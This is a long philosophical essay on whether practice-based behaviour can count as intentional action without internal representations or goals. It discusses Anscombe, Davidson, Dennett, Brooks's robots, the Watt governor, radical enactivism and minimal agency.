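# Agency without internal representations or goals: can practice-based behaviour count as intentional action?

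## What is being denied when behaviour is said to have no representations or goals?

Philosophers of action study the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. Since the 1960s most of them have held that a person acts when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause what her body does. Enactivists reject this as a general account of action. They hold that cognition is an organism's active regulation of its interactions with its surroundings, and that much organised behaviour happens without internal representations to guide it. Some theorists of social practices reach a similar view from sociology. They define a practice as a shared, recurring pattern of doing, such as shopping or checking homework, in which people take up roles. Opponents reply that such behaviour either is not intentional action or still has to be explained by what the agent wants and believes.

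The test case here is a lunch that Wallis (2024) describes in *LLMs and the Human Condition* without appealing to beliefs or goals. He gets hungry, walks to the refrigerator, opens it, sees a packet of gnocchi and cooks it. Hunger sets him moving, the handle "calls out" to him to open the door, the packet catches his eye because he is hungry, and the pan handle and the tap guide what he does next. He compares himself to an insect crossing a pebble beach, which produces a winding path that the beach directs. The gnocchi is in the fridge because he lives in a society with supermarkets and does a weekly shop.

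Most people would instead explain the lunch by saying that he went to the kitchen because he wanted something to eat and believed there was food in the fridge. Wallis concedes that, looking back, he would say the same. His concession does little to settle whether that was his real reason. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, they concluded only that people interpret their own motives instead of observing them directly. Wallis's explanation after the fact may well be correct.

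Wallis's general claim is that a practice happens with or without representations, beliefs, goals, desires or the forming of an intention. This is weaker than claiming that a practice happens without any of them, and some of them can be present when others are absent.

### Action under a description

Elizabeth Anscombe, in a short book of 1957, and Donald Davidson, in papers from 1963 onwards, set the terms of the modern debate. They shared what philosophers now call the standard conception of action, on which an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you know nothing about, Anscombe and Davidson count one event with two descriptions. Alerting the burglar is something you did, even though you didn't do it on purpose, because the same event was intentional as a turning-on of the light. The Routledge Encyclopedia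 of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow strikes a man intentionally and his father unintentionally.

Behaviour therefore counts as action if it is intentional under at least one description. Wallis acted if he opened the fridge door on purpose, even if he did not intend to take part in a practice of eating lunch or to use up the gnocchi.

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water. He pumps to replenish a house's water supply and, because someone has poisoned the water, to kill the people in the house. Each answer he would give to "Why?" supplies a further description under which he acts intentionally. The question still applies if he answers "For no particular reason", but not if he answers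 "I did not know I was doing that". Anscombe also considers a pumper who knows about the poison but says he did not care about it and was only doing his job. By her criteria he pumps intentionally but does not poison intentionally, though she doubts that a man can fix his intentions just by saying what they are. Similarly, someone taking part in a practice can fill a role intentionally without intentionally doing what the role accomplishes.

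Anscombe denied that an action is intentional because of some extra feature present when it is performed. She thought the word "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, and that setting out an agent's practical reasoning describes an order of means and ends that the agent need not have thought through. On her view, one could therefore accept all of Wallis's account of handles and taps and still call his getting lunch intentional, so long as he knew what he was doing and "to get something to eat" was a fair answer to "Why?".

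That knowledge may itself involve representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports an argument, inspired by Anscombe, about a woman writing a letter who breaks off to cook a snack. On this argument, she is still writing the letter because she represents herself as writing it, and this representation guides how she proceeds. So Anscombe's account allows intentional action without inner causes, but it is less clear that it allows it without any representation.

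### The causal theory and the climber

Davidson added a theory of what makes an action intentional. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason, and he held that it explains the action because it causes it. He argued for this using cases where someone has a second reason but doesn't act on it. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Both pairs would justify the trip, but if he went for the haircut, Davidson held that this is true because the desire for a haircut moved him and the desire for soda did not.

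The causal theory of action holds that behaviour is intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Later versions, which Davidson came to accept in part, place an intention between the desire and the movement, because a person can want clean teeth and know where the dentist is without setting off. Some philosophers reject the causal requirement. They identify which reason the agent acted on by asking what she would have done in other circumstances, such as whether Mary would have eaten the asparagus if it had been healthy but not delicious. They think the answer reflects the purposes that make up the action and doesn't depend on underlying mental causes.

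Davidson was among the first to raise a difficulty with the phrase "in the right way". A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement that they would justify, yet he did not let go on purpose. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, notes that the slip is not intentional under any description, so on the standard conception the climber did not act at all. By contrast, a gunman does act if his shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample his victim. He shot at the man on purpose, although "killing him" does not correctly describe what he intentionally did. Philosophers call both cases deviant causal chains.

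Keil shows that adding intentions does not help, because the climber could form the intention to let go and then lose control of his hands. Other repairs rely on how the movement responds to circumstances. If the rope turned out to be sticky, a man who was letting go on purpose would move his hands differently, but the unnerved climber would not. Harry Frankfurt proposed that philosophers should ask what guides a movement while it is under way, rather than what comes before it. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right sort of cause, because that would require exceptionless laws connecting mind and behaviour. Keil agrees, arguing that the distinction between normal and deviant causal chains does not exist in nature.

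On Frankfurt's proposal, a movement is an action because something keeps it on course. An enactivist can say that in the lunch example, the handle, the packet and the hungry body together do this. Kieran Setiya, who also favours guidance, holds that the agent's desire must do the guiding. The climber example is evidence against the bare causal formula, but it doesn't support either of these answers over the other.

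### Representation, content and aboutness

A mental representation is an internal state that stands in for something, is about it, and can guide behaviour. Its content is what it represents to be the case, and any state with content can be wrong. If Wallis believes there is gnocchi in the fridge but someone has eaten it, his belief is false.

Enactivists insist that a state can reliably go along with something without representing it. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, describes a device made of a telescope, a light-sensitive resistor and a little circuitry, in which a lamp comes on when the first star of the evening appears. An observer who believes in planets can take the lamp to mean that Venus is there, but for the device it means at most that light is falling on the resistor. A torch shone down the telescope would also light the lamp, and any mistake would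 then be the observer's. Wallis thinks much of what looks like recognition is detection of this sort. Hunger and the sight of a handle could lead a man to open a door without his having, at that moment, any state representing that there is food behind it.

Someone who says behaviour involves no representations is denying much more than conscious thought. Causal theorists do not require an agent to run through his reasons before acting. Davidson discussed a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. He required only that the cook would have reasoned to the same action from his attitudes if he had been aware of them. So the ease with which people walk to the fridge, which Wallis calls "literally a no brainer", is not by itself evidence against representations.

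The similarity between "intentional" and "intentionality" adds to the confusion. "Intentional" means on purpose. "Intentionality" is the philosophical term for a mental state's power to be about something, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, suggests "aboutness" as its nearest synonym. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the image in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Beliefs, fears and loves all have intentionality, though people don't usually have them on purpose. An intention is another such state, with a special role in producing action.

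Behaviour without aboutness may therefore still have a purpose. To conclude that it has none, an opponent of the enactivists needs the further premise that people act on purpose only when some state about the outcome produces or guides what they do. Causal theorists usually accept this premise, because they take beliefs and desires to be states with content. Anscombe's account does not obviously include it.

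### Represented, unrepresented and ascribed goals

Wallis adapts a second example from Wittgenstein. A brick-layer who wants to build a tower calls for three blocks and then a pyramid, and a child fetches each piece. After enough towers, the child may pick up a pyramid as soon as the third block is in place. The brick-layer sees this and assumes that the child shares his goal. Wallis suggests that the child's brain "might be just doing the stats", having stored a sequence of its own activities and predicting the next one.

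For the brick-layer the tower is a represented goal, an outcome that some state of his stands for and that guides what he does. For the child it is so far only an ascribed goal, one that an observer credits him with to make sense of his behaviour. It may also be an unrepresented goal, an outcome that a system's organisation or history makes it tend towards, though no internal state stands for it. If the child merely repeats a sequence, he will bring the pyramid even when the tower has fallen down, and it is hard to see the finished tower as his goal in any sense. If training has shaped him to make up for fallen blocks, the tower is more plausibly his unrepresented goal. Among enactivists, Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat such goals as transient attractors, conditions towards which the joint activity of body and surroundings settles for a time,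 and others credit even bacteria with the goal of staying in existence.

Someone who says that a piece of behaviour has no goal may thus mean only that no state of the agent represents one. David McFarland went further in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers. He questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour at all. Alan Montefiore thought such concepts were indispensable for explaining how people use language meaningfully, and therefore for understanding human behaviour.

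An agent can also have a goal without being aware of any reason for pursuing it in one way rather than another. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, imagines someone who runs for the last bus and misses it by a wide margin. She may not have had in mind whether she was running to reach the bus before it left or to make the driver see her and wait. She may have felt only dismay at the thought of missing it, but her purpose is still clear. Butterfill contrasts philosophers who explain such actions by the contents of the agent's mind with those who explain them by function, that is, by what the mechanism behind the action is designed to achieve. On Butterfill's reconstruction, both start from something the agent intends and disagree about what makes a given consideration her reason. An explanation by function can therefore accept that the agent represents a goal.

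### The intentional stance and its realist rivals

What would it take for the brick-layer to be right about the child? In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) approached the question through a chess-playing computer. One can predict its moves from its physical state, which would take far too much work, or from its program, which even then was often too complex for its own designers to follow. One can also assume that the computer has certain information and goals, work out the most rational move, and expect that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because the prediction is the same whether we call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". The stance also works on a mouse with a cat on one side and cheese on the other, and people ordinarily use it to predict one another.

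Most causal theorists are instead realists, who hold that ascribing a belief or a goal is correct only if the agent has an internal state with the right content. They disagree about which creatures have such states. Davidson thought that only creatures with language do, while others credit animals with representations wherever that best explains their behaviour. Even then the evidence can be hard to interpret. Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation by desires sometimes does no better than one by drives, and a drive such as hunger can be a mechanism with no content.

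What Wallis is denying depends on whether we accept Dennett's view of beliefs and desires or the realists'. From the intentional stance, we predict that a hungry man will go to the fridge rather than the wardrobe, and that he will find food elsewhere if his supermarket closes. Wallis agrees that he would, but says the man wanders about attentively until something, such as another shop's sign, triggers the practice of shopping. Since both predictions come true, on Dennett's view the man has the relevant beliefs and desires, and Wallis's account of triggers describes how he is built. That account competes with the everyday explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only for a realist, who takes the everyday explanation to be partly about what is inside the man.

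Dennett's view ascribes beliefs too readily, since it lets us take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat set to 65 degrees. When the heating comes on, we can say that the thermostat perceives that the room is too cold, wants it to be 65 degrees, and thinks that flipping its switch will warm it. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that such talk is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that a physical description would not. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and a physiologist would probably find nothing common to all these episodes that other behaviour lacked. The description "it is after food" unifies them. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a description of its wiring covers everything it does. Bennett's criterion therefore justifies ascribing a goal to the hungry man but not to the thermostat,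 though it leaves open whether anything in the man stands for food.

### Three claims about agency without representations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency distinguishes three claims. The first is that some non-human agents have no representational states. The second is that we can and should explain much of what human beings do without ascribing such states to them. The third and most radical is that we can and should explain all agency this way. Whether practice-based behaviour is intentional action is independent of all three.

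If bacteria are agents and represent nothing, Wallis's lunch might be a routine of the same general kind, which he doesn't carry out on purpose. People could still shop and cook on purpose, for the reasons Davidson described, if every agent had representations, even bacteria.

The claim about human beings rests on cases such as driving a familiar car or improvising jazz. If dispositions and the demands of the situation fully explain these, a philosopher who keeps the causal theory will conclude that they are not intentional actions. If such behaviour instead turns out to depend on representations throughout, practice-based behaviour may be intentional in the way the causal theory says. For example, parents check homework because they want their children to learn and believe that checking helps.

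Together, the radical claim and a realist causal theory imply that no behaviour, practice-based or otherwise, has ever been intentional action. An enactivist will more likely give up the causal theory than accept this conclusion. But the radical claim may also be false, perhaps because planning next year's holiday requires representing it, even though walking to the fridge passes Anscombe's test without any representation.

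In each pairing, the result depends on whether intentional action requires a represented goal or belief. Those who offer habits as a counterexample to the causal theory say it does not. Others keep the requirement and limit the theory's scope. On this reading, which the Stanford entry recommends, Davidson described intentional agency as one central kind, and simpler kinds can exist alongside it. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not, whatever they represent, if anything. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of these simpler kinds.

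If the causal theory covers only intentional agency, proving that bacteria act without representing anything would not refute it. An enactivist would need a case in which a person clearly acts on purpose without any belief, desire or intention helping to cause the action. Wallis's lunch could be such a case, but only if his reactive account of it is true and he still got his lunch on purpose.

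## How can behaviour be organised without internal representations?

Wallis explains his lunch by hunger, a door handle and a packet of gnocchi, where most people would cite a desire and a belief. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building machines that work in roughly this way. Most robots of the time built a detailed internal description of their surroundings, used it to calculate a plan and then carried out the plan. They coped badly outside the settings their designers had in mind, and even the most sophisticated could not move around as well as a simple insect.

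### Brooks's layered robots

Brooks set out his alternative in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He built each robot in layers, and every layer connected sensors directly to motors. In one of the first robots, the lowest layer prevented collisions by moving the robot away from whatever approached and stopping it if it was about to hit something. A second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third picked out distant places and drove towards them. The higher layers could override some of the signals in the lower ones, but the lower layers kept running, so the robot still dodged people while it explored. No part of the robot combined all the sensor readings into a single description.

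Herbert, a later robot, moved around the MIT laboratories collecting empty drink cans. One subsystem drove it towards anything shaped like a table. Near a table, a second subsystem, which responded to can-like shapes, was more likely to be triggered, and it turned the robot to face the can. The arm reached out whenever the wheels had stopped, without receiving any message from these subsystems. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and Herbert would take it away as if it had found the can itself. Nothing in the robot stored the sequence of table, can, reach and grasp. Each step left Herbert where it was likely to encounter the trigger for the next, much as opening the fridge puts Wallis in front of the gnocchi.

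*Introduction* (Ward, Silverman and Villalobos, 2017), which opens a journal issue on enactivism, treats these robots as proof that simple forms of intelligence can arise from interacting sensorimotor skills, without a detailed central model. Brooks himself thought that only an observer credits such a robot with central control. But in a later remark, reproduced in a history also called *Intelligence without Representation*, he complained that critics had misread him as rejecting representations of every kind. He had rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". Herbert is therefore better evidence against the need for represented goals than against the need for representations in general.

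In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed with Brooks that a creature can do a great deal without reasoning if its senses respond to the features that matter for its task. But he thought that a creature without concepts would be limited, because some kinds of perception depend on them. Engineers who tried Brooks's design met a more practical problem. Brooks had proposed that the layers communicate "through the world", so that one layer changes the robot's situation and another reacts to the change. The engineers found that very similar situations could call for different responses. Similarly, a cook can't tell by looking at a pan of water whether he has already salted it. He needs a trace of what he did, either in his head or somewhere he can see it, such as a salt cellar he has moved to the other side of the stove.

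### The Watt governor

Brooks's robots still contain separate modules that pass signals to one another. The philosopher Tim van Gelder wanted an example that resembled a computer even less, and in *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995) he chose the device James Watt used to regulate steam engines. A steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a constant speed even as the steam pressure and workload change. Van Gelder first imagined a computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to adjust the throttle valve, makes the adjustment and starts again.

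Watt's governor does none of this. It consists of a spindle that turns with the engine and carries two hinged arms with a weight on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve a little, so less steam gets through and the engine slows. When the engine slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder gave an equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

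Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is a constant for the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The left side is the arms' acceleration. The terms on the right are, in order, the outward effect of the spinning, the pull of gravity and friction, which stops the arms from swinging up and down indefinitely.

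If the engine's speed stays fixed, the arms settle where the outward effect and gravity balance, at cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). A faster engine makes the right side smaller, so the angle is larger. For example, if the arms rest at 60 degrees, a 10% increase in speed will raise them to about 66 degrees.

In a working engine, the arms also change the speed. Their angle sets the valve, the valve controls the steam, and the steam changes ω, which goes back into the equation. The angle and the speed are therefore coupled, meaning that each continuously and simultaneously influences how the other is changing. Van Gelder argued that representation is too simple a relation to describe this coupling. He also pointed out that the governor's operation has no separate steps in which one representation could turn into another. He offered the governor as a model of how brains, bodies and surroundings might interact,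 though he did not think it was itself a cognitive system.

The equations make clear what coupling means for an engine, but it is less clear what it means for a person in a kitchen. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, complain that enactivists rely heavily on the notion without defining it. Some enactivists have at least said that two commuters who take the same subway and exchange body heat do not thereby form one coupled system. Wallis and his fridge interact more than that, since the handle affects how he moves and he moves the handle. But the fridge has no effect on him for most of the afternoon, so continuous mutual influence, like the governor's, can describe only part of how he came to have lunch.

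### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that Watt's governor does contain a representation. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve by itself, so Watt added arms whose angle varies with the speed and can move the valve. On Bechtel's view, the angle stands in for the speed, and the valve mechanism uses it as a stand-in. The angle can apparently also misrepresent the speed. If a hinge rusts and the arms stick in a low position, the valve will stay open as though the engine were running slowly.

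Van Gelder had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that the arms' angle corresponds to the engine's speed, but only once the system has settled. When the workload suddenly changes, the arms take time to catch up, and until then nobody could read the speed from the angle. This is a weak reason to deny that the arms represent the speed, because a thermometer also lags behind the weather and most people would say that it briefly shows the wrong temperature. His better argument was that representation adds nothing to the explanation, since someone with the equations can predict everything the governor will do without describing the angle as a sign of the speed.

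Applied generally, that argument would wrongly imply that a desktop computer doesn't compute, because differential equations also describe its voltages. Andy Clark and Rick Grush made a similar point about brain circuits that predict the results of movement. They accepted that such a circuit can be viewed as a small dynamical system linked to a larger one, but asked which description is more useful for cognitive science.

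The opposite mistake is to find a representation wherever an inner state responds to an input and affects what happens next. William Ramsey has warned that such a loose notion would fit almost anything. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) showed how easy it is to produce such a description. They rewrote the mathematics of Watt's governor so that the governor can be described as predicting the engine's behaviour and reducing its prediction errors. They attributed the resulting model to the observer, not the governor.

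The dispute over the arms concerns the engine's actual speed. Van Gelder's comparison works better for the desired speed. In the computational governor, the desired speed is a stored number that the device compares with its latest measurement. Watt's governor has no changing state that plays this role. The length and weight of its parts, and how the linkage connects them to the valve, determine the speed at which the engine settles. So even if Bechtel is right that the arms represent something, the governor can keep an engine at a target speed without representing that target.

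### Affordances in place of an inner picture

People need to respond to more than one quantity, and they usually respond to objects with uses. Traditionally, the explanation is that light reaching the eye gives the brain poor and ambiguous information, from which the brain reconstructs the scene, then works out what the objects are and what to do about them. James Gibson, the psychologist who coined the term "affordance", rejected this account in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that perceivers squint, look closer and walk around, and that the light they sample in doing so has enough structure to specify what is there. He also thought that they first perceive what their surroundings offer them, so that a creature with hands of the right size perceives a mug as something to pick up.

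If this is right, the perceiver doesn't need an inner picture of the situation. She can look at the mug instead of reconstructing it, and she sees that it is graspable without having to deduce it. A review of Mark Rowlands's book *Body Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the idea with a ride from Aix to Ghent. One rider could follow directions stored in memory, and another could follow road signs, which are representations outside the head. A third, who has made the trip many times, decides to go to Ghent, gets on his horse and lets the landscape guide them both. The landscape offers a way forward at each point without representing the route, but it does not explain the rider's decision to go to Ghent.

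Schlicht and Starzak doubt that affordances can replace internal representations to this extent. They read radical enactivists as claiming that the brain need not process anything before someone perceives an affordance, and they cite research on vision against this claim. A person can lose the ability to see colour or movement while the rest of her vision stays intact. This suggests that the brain processes such features separately and has to combine them before anyone can see a car as something to drive. Many affordances also depend on facts that are not visible. In many countries a mailbox looks much like a litter bin, so you need to know something about the postal system to see which one will get a letter delivered.

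Shaun Gallagher, an enactivist, accepts that his visual system does a great deal of distributed processing when he sees his car. He calls the question of how the brain puts the results together "a problem for the neuroscientist; not for the perceiver". Schlicht and Starzak reply that a believer in representations can also accept direct perception if it is only a claim about how seeing feels. If it is a claim about what the brain does, they argue, the evidence is against it.

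An enactivist can agree that the brain processes a great deal and deny that the processing consists of representations, just as one can describe every linkage in Watt's governor without calling any of them a symbol. Schlicht and Starzak allow for this reply but find it empty so far. Hutto and Myin describe the brain as anticipating, influencing and coordinating responses, and Gallagher borrows the phrase "set up to be set off". Neither description explains how the brain gets from patches of colour to a graspable mug, whereas the representational theory at least specifies what the brain does. This is a good reason to prefer representations as a working hypothesis about vision, but it doesn't rule out other accounts, and Schlicht and Starzak themselves call the choice an empirical question.

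Their other objection is that a brain set up to be triggered by its surroundings would respond too rigidly. The enactivist can explain some flexibility by including the body. A fridge handle attracts a man when he is hungry but not after a meal. But suppose he is hungry, sees the gnocchi and leaves it alone because his sister is coming to dinner tomorrow. The packet looks the same and he is just as hungry. He holds back because of a dinner that has not happened yet, and something that isn't there cannot trigger a response. Philosophers call abilities of this sort representation-hungry, and they are the hardest cases for every theory of this kind.

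### Radical enactivism and the hard problem of content

Enactivists disagree about how much to reject. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* calls their view and its direct descendants original enactivism. Original enactivists start from the way living things produce and maintain themselves, and hold that this makes certain things matter to an organism, as sugar matters to a bacterium that feeds on it. They deny that minds ever pick up or process information from the environment. Sensorimotor enactivists, such as Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, focus on perceptual experience, which they explain by a perceiver's practical grasp of how her sensations change as she moves. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's radical enactivism is mainly about content.

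Hutto and Myin set out their central argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). A scientific theory of the mind can assume that some things covary with others, as activity in part of the brain may covary with the presence of an edge in front of the eyes. But covariation is not content, in the brain any more than in Wallis's star detector, because a state with content sets conditions that the world may or may not meet. Anyone who explains behaviour by contentful brain states therefore has to explain how those states came to set such conditions, using only what natural science provides. They call this the hard problem of content.

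Teleosemantics is the best-known attempt at a solution. Its defenders, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, add biological function to covariation. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and natural selection preserved the mechanism behind this because it helped frogs eat. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the mechanism has failed to do what it was selected for. This function provides a standard by which the frog's state can be wrong, and teleosemanticists conclude that the state therefore has content.

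Hutto and Myin accept the biology but think it doesn't show that the frog's state has content. Where frogs evolved, flies, frog food and small dark moving things nearly always went together, so a frog that caught one caught the others. Selection therefore explains what frogs respond to, but it does not settle whether the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing". These contents differ, since a moving pellet can be small and dark without being food. Teleosemanticists disagree about how to choose between them. Millikan appeals to what the frog must catch for snapping to benefit it, which favours "food", while Neander appeals to what the frog's visual system can detect, which favours "small dark moving thing". They agree about the biological facts, and their disagreement is what we should expect if those facts don't determine the content. A defender of content can still reply that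 a state may have content even if that content is imprecise, just as a map may represent a coast while leaving a border vague.

Hutto and Myin conclude that selection gives the frog only a target. On their view, the most basic minds are directed at things in the world without representing them as being any particular way. They describe this directedness as an attitude of the whole organism that shows in its behaviour, rather than a property of a brain state. Content comes later, with language and the social practices in which people correct one another. They accept that adult humans have beliefs that can be true or false, so they can accept that Wallis believed there was gnocchi in the fridge. But they deny that seeing the handle and reaching for it required any such state.

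Many philosophers have thought that being directed at a mug is the same thing as representing it, which would make directedness without content unintelligible. One reason for their view is that people can think about what does not exist. A child who wants to meet Santa Claus is not related to him as she is to a ball she kicks, and the usual explanation is that her desire has a content that nothing satisfies. Hutto and Myin can accept this explanation for a child who talks. But the example suggests that contentless directedness works best when its object is present, or at least exists and has affected the organism.

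Schlicht and Starzak think that directedness without representation may well be the right description of some very simple organisms. A useful test case is the bacterium *E. coli*, which keeps swimming in one direction while the supply of nutrients improves and tumbles at random when it gets worse. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that this requires one mechanism that registers current conditions and another that keeps a record of conditions a moment ago. One can call the record a representation of the past or a chemical trace that the bacterium is built to react to, and its swimming fits both descriptions. Schlicht and Starzak leave open whether bacteria have representations, but add that even if they have none, it would not follow that perception and memory in animals work without them.

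Critics press Hutto and Myin harder on affordances, because people can misperceive them. A rotten bench can look fit to sit on but collapse when used, and a baseball glued to a table looks throwable but is not. If seeing an affordance can be inaccurate, it has accuracy conditions, and Hutto and Myin themselves write that "there is content wherever there are specified conditions of satisfaction". The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an enactivist answer to a similar case, in which a mountain looks climbable from a distance but turns out not to be when the climber gets close. According to the review, the climber has not misrepresented anything, because the mountain had an affordance relative to her skills at that distance and in that light, and the affordance disappeared when she came nearer.

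This answer does not work for the baseball, which was never throwable at any distance. Hutto and Myin's treatment of the frog suggests a better one. When someone grabs the ball and fails to throw it, her response has misfired, but this can happen without anything inside her having specified how the world should be. Hutto and Myin would then have to explain why the ball looks throwable even to someone who leaves it alone. She has made no response that could misfire, yet something still seems wrong with how the ball looks to her.

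### Gallagher and Rowlands on catching a ball

Several philosophers who are sympathetic to embodied approaches think that action needs at least minimal representation. Clark and Michael Wheeler propose action-oriented representations, which are short-lived maps of the surroundings in terms of what the agent can do there. Rowlands thinks that some bodily movements are themselves representational, such as the way a fielder positions his fingers as a ball flies towards him, or the way a pianist's fingers move during a piece by Chopin. He calls these movements pre-intentional acts. The agent doesn't decide on each one, but together they help to carry out something the agent does intend.

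Rowlands also uses an experiment on eye movements that Alfred Yarbus published in 1967. Yarbus showed people a painting of six women and a man who has just arrived, and recorded where they looked. He gave them different tasks, such as judging the ages of the people in the painting, remembering their clothes or estimating how long the visitor had been away. The path their eyes took changed systematically with the task. People judging ages, for instance, looked at the faces. The viewers did not choose these eye movements and were not aware of making them.

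According to Rowlands, such movements meet five conditions for being representational. They carry information about something else, they have the function of tracking it, they can misrepresent it, they combine into larger structures, and they can be decoupled from it, occurring even when it is absent. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, objects most strongly to the claim that they can be decoupled. A fielder can later remember how he caught the ball, or repeat the gesture with no ball in sight. But his fingers are then no longer doing what they did in the catch, where they had to keep responding to the ball to be part of catching it.

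Rowlands replied that Gallagher had misunderstood the condition. He argued that a movement is decoupled when it misrepresents, as when the fielder's fingers point up but should point down, and that this can happen in the middle of a real catch. Gallagher answers that misrepresenting something is different from being decoupled from it. When a person imagines an action that she should not and never will perform, her imagining is decoupled from action but need not misrepresent anything.

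Rowlands calls the fielder's finger movements representational but denies that they are representations, because a representation has to help explain behaviour and these movements are the behaviour. Gallagher objects that the position of the fingers helps explain why the fielder caught or dropped the ball. By Rowlands's own conditions, the movements should then count as full representations, which is the conclusion Rowlands wanted to avoid. Gallagher himself denies that the movements are representational at all. He agrees that they track things and can fail, but he explains this by how perception keeps the body adjusting to the ball's path.

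Gallagher's requirement may be too strict. The dot on a satellite navigation screen represents where the car is, even though it is useful only while it keeps updating. Gallagher's best answer is that the dot has a user. An onlooker can learn about the shape of a mug from the shape of the hand reaching for it, but Gallagher denies that the hand's shape serves as information for the reacher's own system. This is plausible for hands, but less so for the brain circuits that Clark and Grush describe, which predict the feedback from a movement before it arrives. The motor system uses these predictions in place of the feedback. Gallagher points out that the circuits also depend on feedback that has just come in, and Clark and Grush concede that the circuits are not fully decouplable. The two sides largely agree about how the circuits work, but disagree about whether standing in for an event a moment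 away is enough to make something a representation.

In Gallagher's own account, the fielder's finger movements get their meaning partly from the ball and partly from the fielder's goal. Yarbus's results fit this well. His viewers all looked at the same painting, but their eyes moved differently because he had asked them different questions. So if Gallagher is right, the movements that make up a catch or a glance need not represent anything, but explaining them still involves mentioning what the person is trying to do.

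## Can an organism have a goal that nothing in it represents?

A bacterium swimming towards sugar can't report what it is trying to do, as a fielder catching a ball can, and enactivists doubt that anything inside it represents its survival. Most of them still hold that it has goals of its own. They usually rely on the definition of agency in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). Earlier definitions tended to describe an agent as something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, which leaves "acts" and "goals" unexplained. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to specify what kind of system has goals without assuming that it is already an agent.

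### Three conditions for minimal agency

Their first condition is individuality: an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but only the observer's convenience makes them one thing. A cell is one thing without an observer, because its chemical reactions produce the enzymes and membrane they need. Each process in this network depends on at least one other, sustains at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network therefore determines what belongs to the cell. Sugar outside the membrane is part of the environment because it doesn't depend on the cell, even though the cell depends on it.

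An agent must also be a source of its interactions with the environment, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but then a gliding bird would hardly be acting, since the wind does most of the work. They also considered a statistical test of whether changes in the agent come before changes outside it. This would struggle to distinguish someone diving into the sea from someone falling off a cliff, because gravity and air treat the two alike for all but a split second. They settled on the idea that an agent modulates its coupling with the environment:

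dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. The first two equations describe ordinary coupling, like that between Watt's governor and its engine, in which the two sides have the same role. In the third, the agent's own state changes one or more of the conditions, p, over some period T. For example, the diver's legs push off the rock, which replaces the condition of standing with that of free fall, and gravity then produces the rest of the movement. An agent must change such conditions repeatedly and systematically, though not necessarily continuously.

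Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose whether to treat a quantity as a condition or as an ordinary variable. A modeller could write the equations for Watt's engine so that the valve opening is a condition that the governor changes. The asymmetry would then depend partly on the modeller's choice, which is awkward for a definition meant not to depend on an observer.

The remaining condition is normativity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her body produces her tremor, but the tremor is not something she does. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this is because the tremor is not subject to any norm of hers. An agent regulates its interactions by a norm that its own organisation generates, so it can succeed or fail, whereas planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Meeting a norm is not enough for agency. When a cat pulls her kitten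 close on a cold night, the kitten's temperature stays within the range its body needs, but the cat is the one acting.

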